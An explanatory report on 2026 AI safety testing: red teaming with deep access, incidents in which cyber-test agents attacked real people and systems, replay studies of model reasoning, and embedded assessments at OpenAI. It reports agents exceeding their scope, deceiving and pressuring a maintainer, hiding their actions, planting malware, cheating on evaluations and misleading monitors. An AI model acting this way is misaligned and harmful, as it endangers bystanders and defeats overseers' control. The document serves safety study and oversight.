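In AISI's next published test of these models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the cyber safeguards and ran the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it. In the playbook's terms, this is a capability result. It can't show how well the safeguards work, but it shows how much would depend on them if a malicious user had access to the model.

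### What deep access gains and loses

Feedback can make a search for weaknesses much faster. Suppose an attack needs five adjustments, each with ten possible settings, and works only when all five are right. A tester who sees only "blocked" may have to try up to 100,000 combinations, while one who sees a score rise after each correct adjustment needs at most 50 tries. Real safeguards are less tidy, but the example shows why Anthropic shared live scores and OpenAI shared its monitors' reasoning. With a few weeks before a launch, a developer will usually prefer finding more flaws to testing under the conditions an ordinary user would face.

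However, the result no longer measures how hard the product is to attack. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI could find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to reach. If AISI needs ten hours to find a failure, an outsider might need a thousand, or might give up. Nobody can work out the outsider's time from AISI's without another test.

Outside attackers can sometimes narrow the gap with insiders through a leak, a published description of the filters, or practice on a similar open model. Outsiders may therefore later be able to find a flaw that only an insider could find this year, so it is still worth fixing. It would be a mistake to report the flaw as an immediate danger to the public, or to treat insiders' difficulty in finding the next one as proof that outsiders can't find it.

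Testing in two stages could recover some realism. Testers would first develop an attack with deep access, then try it on the released product through ordinary accounts, with bans and all other protections on. For OpenAI's biological safeguards, the second stage could have measured how many accounts an attacker loses before succeeding, which the company could only infer from the number of flags. It would also have shown whether a finished jailbreak attracts attention when a different person uses it.

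### What readers cannot check about a fix

A fix may block only the attack that prompted it, so the most informative result of a retest is how long skilled people need to find a new attack. If the first jailbreak took six hours to find and the next also took six hours, the update would have achieved little, even if it blocked the first one perfectly.

A company's own report rarely gives that figure. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra card explains that OpenAI built these tests from attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models, so a low score for the older model was to be expected. OpenAI drew half the attacks from an automated attacker it had not used in training, which was a useful precaution. But the company chose the attackers, the grader and the model versions, and it tested the model without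 the product's filters.

Readers also have to trust the developer about which configuration customers received. With GPT-5.5, a configuration issue stopped AISI from verifying the result, even though AISI is a government institute that works closely with the developer. Customers cannot see the safeguards' settings. The Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withholds further details in that report because they could help attackers.

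As with GAO's covert tests, an institute could report the results of a retest without revealing the attack. It could say whether the old method still worked and how long its experts then searched for a new one. AISI made a disclosure of this kind when it said it could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration. That disclosure does not help an attacker, and customers would not learn it from OpenAI's playbook.

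## Tests that reached real systems: the incidents of summer 2026

In late July 2026, two outside testers, AISI and Irregular, discovered that AI agents in their tests had attacked real people or computers. AISI had been testing companies' misuse safeguards for more than a year, and Irregular is the security lab that tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability. Both used versions of the models with fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. Wrong assumptions usually spoil a test's conclusion about the model, but in these tests they also put people outside the tests at risk.

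### AISI's cyber test, 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report*. The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

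OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents were supposed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. The instructions did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

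In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that a target might install. It submitted malicious code to a public GitHub project unrelated to the test, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the contents.

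Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, recognised the malware and warned the maintainer, who rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, says that the agent tried to hide what it had done and used a fake account to discredit Demir. AISI found no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

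The GPT-5.6 Sol agent signed up for outside services and placed attack code, meant for the range, on a publicly accessible server. For some of this, it used a GitHub login token that another company's agent had left in public. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence that an outside system had contacted the server.

That token was one way the runs affected one another. One agent had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come to 21%, but because the runs weren't independent, this is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would misbehave on its own.

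On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. By then the activity had gone on for three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

### Irregular's open connection

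Irregular intended its capture-the-flag exercises to run without internet access and told the models they had none, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one exercise, the name of the fictional target matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw. It then found login details and used them to operate the site.

OpenAI reports that Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI doesn't name the model, date the test or explain how Irregular noticed the problem.

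Anthropic found four similar cases in cyber tests it runs before releasing a model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the design of all four tests to one unnamed partner. In each test, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The partner was probably Irregular, because OpenAI mentions that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other companies' models.

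The agents in Anthropic's tests did more damage than those in AISI's:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
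- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, but Anthropic missed it until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR to review. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

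### Which assumptions somebody had checked

| Assumption | How the testers treated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The models run without their usual cyber filters (both) | Stated and deliberate | As planned |
| Agents need the internet to fetch tools (AISI) | Stated and deliberate | Some also used it to deceive people |
| The exercise has no internet connection (Irregular) | Stated, even to the model, but false | The model reached a real website |
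| Agents will attack only the range (AISI) | Partly stated in the instructions; otherwise AISI relied on the models' training | Agents went outside it in 10 runs |
| A made-up target exists only in the exercise (Irregular) | Apparently unexamined | A real site had the same name |
| The agent can solve the task by the intended route (AISI) | Not checked well enough | Faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they had to go beyond the scope |
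| One run can't affect another (AISI) | Apparently unexamined | Agents reused what others had left online |

Irregular's case shows that assumptions need to be tested as well as stated. A short program that tried to contact an outside website before each run could have revealed the open connection. The false statement may also have made matters worse, since a model told that it has no internet access has good reason to conclude that any website it reaches is part of the exercise.

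AISI knew its connection was open. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, four days before the agents' first unsanctioned actions, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was already evidence that agents wouldn't reliably keep to the intended task, although cheating on an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

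Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI agrees that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour, though it had not expected anything this severe. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Telling the model that its target was real

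In August, AISI could not say how far the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them. If Mythos 5 had made a reasonable mistake, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the supply-chain attack from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary. The researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" in that summary, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another program imitated the internet's responses, so the agent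 could not reach anyone.

The team let the agent continue and, separately, asked it direct questions about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so this doesn't mean it would have delivered malicious code every time.

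Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. They find this concerning, but the order did stop the attack in the other 22 runs, whereas 16 pieces of evidence had stopped none. AISI's original instructions contained no rule against deceiving people or misusing the internet. Adding one would probably have helped, but it would not have been enough. If nine agents reached the same point and each independently had a 12% chance of ignoring the order, there would be a 68% chance that at least one ignored it. An order in the original instructions might work better than one in a summary, but the study didn't test that.

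Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the test's designers, even though many human programmers keep such a file. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

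That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was human and a model arguing for that conclusion could use valid reasons, with less need for invalid ones. The comparison with other models is more convincing, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

Anthropic found a similar bias when it studied the PyPI attack. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during the attack. In Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 stopped when it got unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker hints made little difference.

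Other models had the same problem. In the replay of AISI's incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 gave answers that their actions clearly contradicted.

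Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

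Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour. They may have done better because they had improved or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fake, but it still attacked targets outside its instructions. Its 32% result is therefore a doubtful guide to what it would do on the real internet.

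When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason stated in their outputs was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. A low score for such a model may therefore rise once the model gets better at tasks such as opening accounts.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic was a disinterested judge, because AISI was studying a failure in its own test and Anthropic was studying its own model. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning described the internet as simulated, but by September it regretted relying so heavily on what the model said it believed. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its incident for an independent review.

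### Who was told, and what AISI changed

Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July and paused the tests. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after stopping its own test, and published its report the next day. AISI had already told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The report doesn't date those notices, though their timing matters because a malicious file remains dangerous until its recipient knows what it is.

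AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and began looking for similar behaviour in past ones. By the time of iTnews' report, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August:

1. Tighter controls on internet access. In August, AISI had said that staff would have to justify opening a connection, which had previously been the default for this kind of test.
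2. Monitoring during the test. The plan was for a system that could flag or block an action outside the scope as it happened.
3. A review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Designers should assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could damage, and check that the intended solution works.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI called a first phase. AISI resumed most of its evaluations, and METR's review was still to come.

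The monitoring will be difficult to get right. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. AISI's alarm in July came from network traffic, which an agent can't explain away in its reasoning.

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends a threat model for the test itself, covering how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises testers to use login details that expire quickly and to practise an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the replay study's results.

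### The security of outside access

Outside testing also creates risks for the developer. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, had studied these risks two months before the incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, which would include Irregular but not AISI.

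Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The table adds an illustrative risk to each.

| Level | What the tester gets | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to requests | A thief steals the tester's login and uses the model until the developer notices |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well | An attacker who obtains those signals uses them to refine a jailbreak |
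| White-box | The model's weights, design, training data and development documents | A thief copies the weights, which the developer can never recall |

The study sorts the dangers into seven categories. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Testers might accidentally expose information, lose control of their login details, or keep access after it should have ended. Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The study rates each risk for six types of access, then assigns technical, procedural and contractual protections to the developer, the tester or both. For example, a tester might get only the access a particular test requires, for a fixed period.

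The danger in July came from what the agent could reach, which none of the seven categories directly describes. Nobody stole a model or broke into a tester's account. This danger doesn't depend on how much of the model a tester can see. An agent can attack a third party even if its tester has only black-box access, and a tester could study a model's weights in a sealed room without endangering anyone outside it. Developers and testers therefore need to decide the tester's access and the agent's access separately, and limit each to what is necessary.

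### Whether tighter controls will restrict independent testing

The case for controlling what agents can reach is strong. The maintainer, the student and the companies whose systems the agents entered never agreed to take part in a test, and some of them lost data or had to deal with a break-in. A serious accident could also do more to stop independent testing than any security rule would.

The controls can still make a test less realistic. AISI opened the connection because real attackers have one, and a test without it could make a model look less dangerous than it is. If the agent only needs to download tools, testers can keep much of the realism by supplying local copies or allowing a short list of websites. Testing whether an agent would deceive people is harder, because the safe way to do it is with simulated people, and GPT-6 Astra usually noticed the simulation.

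Security work also takes time. AISI's pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical rating in cybersecurity. A small non-profit without help from a national security agency could take much longer to make similar changes. Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain such tests. Shared containment designs would help smaller testers more than a list of requirements would.

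Another worry is that developers will decide which tests are safe enough. In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Both companies have good reason to do this, but they could also use strict conditions to avoid awkward results. Hurel and colleagues write that developers already restrict access for security reasons, which leaves testers without the information they need to do their work properly.

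Outsiders' access can also change for political reasons. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) then reported, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had dropped a request for American developers not to share models with AISI before release.

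On balance, the incidents justify strict limits on what agents can reach, but they don't justify giving outside testers less access to the models or less freedom to publish. Anthropic was running its own pre-release tests when Claude broke into other people's systems, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented those attacks. A common standard for test environments that also applied to developers would protect bystanders without giving companies a new reason to refuse outside testers.

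## Assessors working inside OpenAI, 2026

Outside assessors have usually tested unreleased models over a remote connection, shortly before launch. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of them work from the companies' offices. This arrangement, called an embedded assessment, also gives assessors access to the developer's internal systems and staff, so they can examine how the company trains, monitors and uses its models as well as how the finished product behaves.

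OpenAI announced agreements of this kind with four organisations in November 2026. The work had barely begun by early December, so the public can judge little beyond the terms so far.

### Why testing a finished model can be too late

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating an accident in its internal testing. Its models had got around restrictions on internet access and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research is a lab that studies scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

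Apollo argues that some of the most severe harms could happen inside the company long before a release. For example, a model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider who can only send the model questions learns nothing about these procedures.

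Apollo's other concern is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the lab had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

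An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be well behaved or to behave well only when it suspects a test. A well-behaved model would pass a test 95% of the time, and the other kind 90% of the time. After a pass, the assessor should be about 51% confident that the model is well behaved, up from 50%. More tests of the same sort would add little. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company could add much more, since the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

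Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still sound for risks that arise inside a company, but it is weaker for misuse by customers, where testers should attack the finished product with all its filters. GPT-4's outside testers mostly saw early versions, and their findings were a poor guide to the version the public got.

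METR had already tried working on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks red teaming part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The assessors could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

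Charnock and colleagues think on-site work can be safer for the developer than remote access, because the company can keep physical control of sensitive systems. But assessors on site will come across more trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have long inspected on site, though they have legal powers that AI assessors lack.

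### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would help verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. According to Charnock and colleagues, he committed to an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

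"Employee-like" access is ambiguous because employees of a large company don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues propose a usable standard, which is to give assessors the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers working on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the assessor.

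OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September. Lama Ahmad, the first author of the company's 2024 white paper on red teaming, wrote them. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document sets out four areas of assessment and seven principles for the work. The principles start from the safety claim, a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims and must state what risk remains.

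One of the four areas is the safety cases, from training to release. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. Another area is the safeguards, which assessors would attack with a partial view of the system's internals. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes (closed environments for running software) under realistic conditions.

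This is a larger role than the one the white paper described for outsiders. In 2024, they looked for flaws in a model and OpenAI decided what the flaws meant. An assessor who checks a safety case can find that the company's argument is wrong even though the model behaved well in every test, for instance because nobody followed a condition the argument depended on.

### Three dismissals in October

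On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

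The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public cannot check either account, and the two are partly compatible, since the information an outside assessor most needs may also be information that company policy restricts. An employee could break a rule about sensitive material while doing something useful for safety, and the company could enforce that rule sincerely or selectively. Either way, unless the rules are very clear, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. The terms for staff interviews therefore matter more than they did a few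 months earlier.

Later in October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that, in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research had found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this.

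### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work, and Apollo and Transluce published their own descriptions.

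In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model with rewards, so that it repeats what scored well. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

| Assessor | Question | Team and duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months | At first, selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
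| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Interpretability researchers, who will publish findings as the work progresses | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Two assessments, the second (on monitoring) agreed only in preliminary form | Saved versions, records of training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
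| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety-case documents |

Apollo's questions come from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason about subversion, someone would detect it.

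The third claim is very hard to confirm, though a single clear attempt would disprove it. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the usual 95% bound, or 30,000 attempts in 100 million records. Software can search far more records than people can read, but the result then depends on whether the software recognises an attempt. The third claim therefore needs support from the fourth, which is about detection.

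METR can set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it learns, but only for one training run, OpenAI's largest. That run is a sensible place to start because the risks of a new method may show up there first. Finding no problems in it would not rule out problems in the company's other runs.

Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, which affects how much weight the safety cases that rely on them deserve. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

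Goodfire's work is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This reported interest is relevant to how readers weigh Goodfire's conclusions, though it doesn't rule out honest work. The collaboration may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much of an independent check.

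### Scope, staff interviews and disputes

OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Most details of how this works come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's statements.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. A list of refused requests could show a pattern, such as a company readily sharing test results but not the records of how it responded to alarms.

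Staff interviews have tighter rules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that one monitor was off for a weekend. If the logs confirm this, Apollo has independent evidence. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

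Such a rule makes sense because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, while the company can later be held to account for a formal statement. But the rule works badly for an employee who wants to raise a problem that managers would rather not confirm. Asking for a statement may reveal who talked, and the employee will remember what happened in October.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and provides independent oversight. If those steps are not enough, it can go to the committee directly. This takes a complaint beyond the managers whose work is under review but keeps it within OpenAI's governance. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually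 adding a government body to handle particularly serious concerns that the company's bodies have failed to resolve.

### Conflicts of interest and time to fix findings

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. In 2025, OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and that payment never depended on the results. An assessor that refuses payment has one less reason to please OpenAI, but it still has a reason to do so if it hopes for broader access next year.

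OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some vetting is reasonable when people will handle unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out a persistent critic. Readers could judge whether this had happened if Transluce's final report also stated how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

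OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually bars people for a time from jobs where their inside knowledge would be valuable. Charnock and colleagues recommend one to protect the developer's trade secrets. It can also protect the assessment if it stops an assessor from negotiating for a job at OpenAI while judging its work.

Under the September principles, developers also get time to fix problems before the findings are published. OpenAI's November protocols refer to "responsible disclosure periods". The case for a delay is strong when someone could exploit the gap, as it is for flaws reported by researchers without a contract. It is weaker for many of the questions in these pilots. If Transluce finds that a test for deception misses most deception, an attacker gains little from knowing it, and OpenAI may need months of research to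 build a better test. For findings like that, setting a fixed publication date is more useful than waiting for the fix.

### What OpenAI may withhold and what assessors may say

In November 2025, before the new terms, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract itself, so assessors bound by those clauses could not explain the restrictions without permission. OpenAI did approve several assessors' reports, including METR's on GPT-5, and in one extract most confidentiality obligations expired after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

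Publication by OpenAI was not a substitute, because the company may leave some outside findings out. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, OpenAI said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

The 2026 agreements allow more. The table combines the terms Apollo and Transluce have described. Each organisation has its own agreement, so one may have a right that the other lacks.

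| Material | What OpenAI may do | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion (Apollo) | Request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | The effect of redactions on its conclusions and on readers' ability to assess them |
| Intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) | See the report in advance and request redactions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
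| Results on internal-only models (Transluce) | Rely on a ban on publication | Results on released models only |
| What employees said (Apollo) | Decline to attest to it | Anything it can establish independently, and the fact that OpenAI declined |
| Requests for more access (Transluce) | Refuse them | What it asked for, the answer and the effect on its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

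This right matters because the same investigation could be described as "We found no attempts at subversion" or "We found none in the records we saw, but OpenAI declined to show us records from two teams." Under the 2025 contract terms, OpenAI could have approved the first sentence and refused the second. Still, readers of the second sentence learn only that something is missing, and can't tell whether the two teams were working on an ordinary commercial secret or had a serious failure. Most reports will probably contain some redactions, so the assessor's judgement of how much each one matters will be more informative than the fact that it exists.

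It is also unclear whether Transluce can refuse a redaction "request" from OpenAI. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, which suggests that it can. Yet it expects that redactions could prevent it from sharing its full evidence, and disputes over them go to OpenAI's executives and then the committee. The announcement doesn't state who decides if Transluce and OpenAI still disagree after that. Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that OpenAI can keep confidential evidence out of the public report.

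The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The main argument for embedded assessment was that dangers can arise in models long before the public sees them. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so a worrying result would reach people with authority over the company, but outsiders would have to trust them to act on it. Transluce doesn't say whether it may publish the results if OpenAI later releases the model.

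A company's formal rights over a review don't always predict how it will behave. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's outside review of part of its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. These terms were worse on paper than Apollo's at OpenAI, but the public got the whole review. However, METR had based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so there was less confidential evidence to dispute. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic, which has since announced deeper access for evaluators.

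### The dispute over employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence that the first phase does not meet Altman's pledge, at least for one of the four assessors.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who sees only an agreed list of documents may never learn about problems that nobody wrote up.

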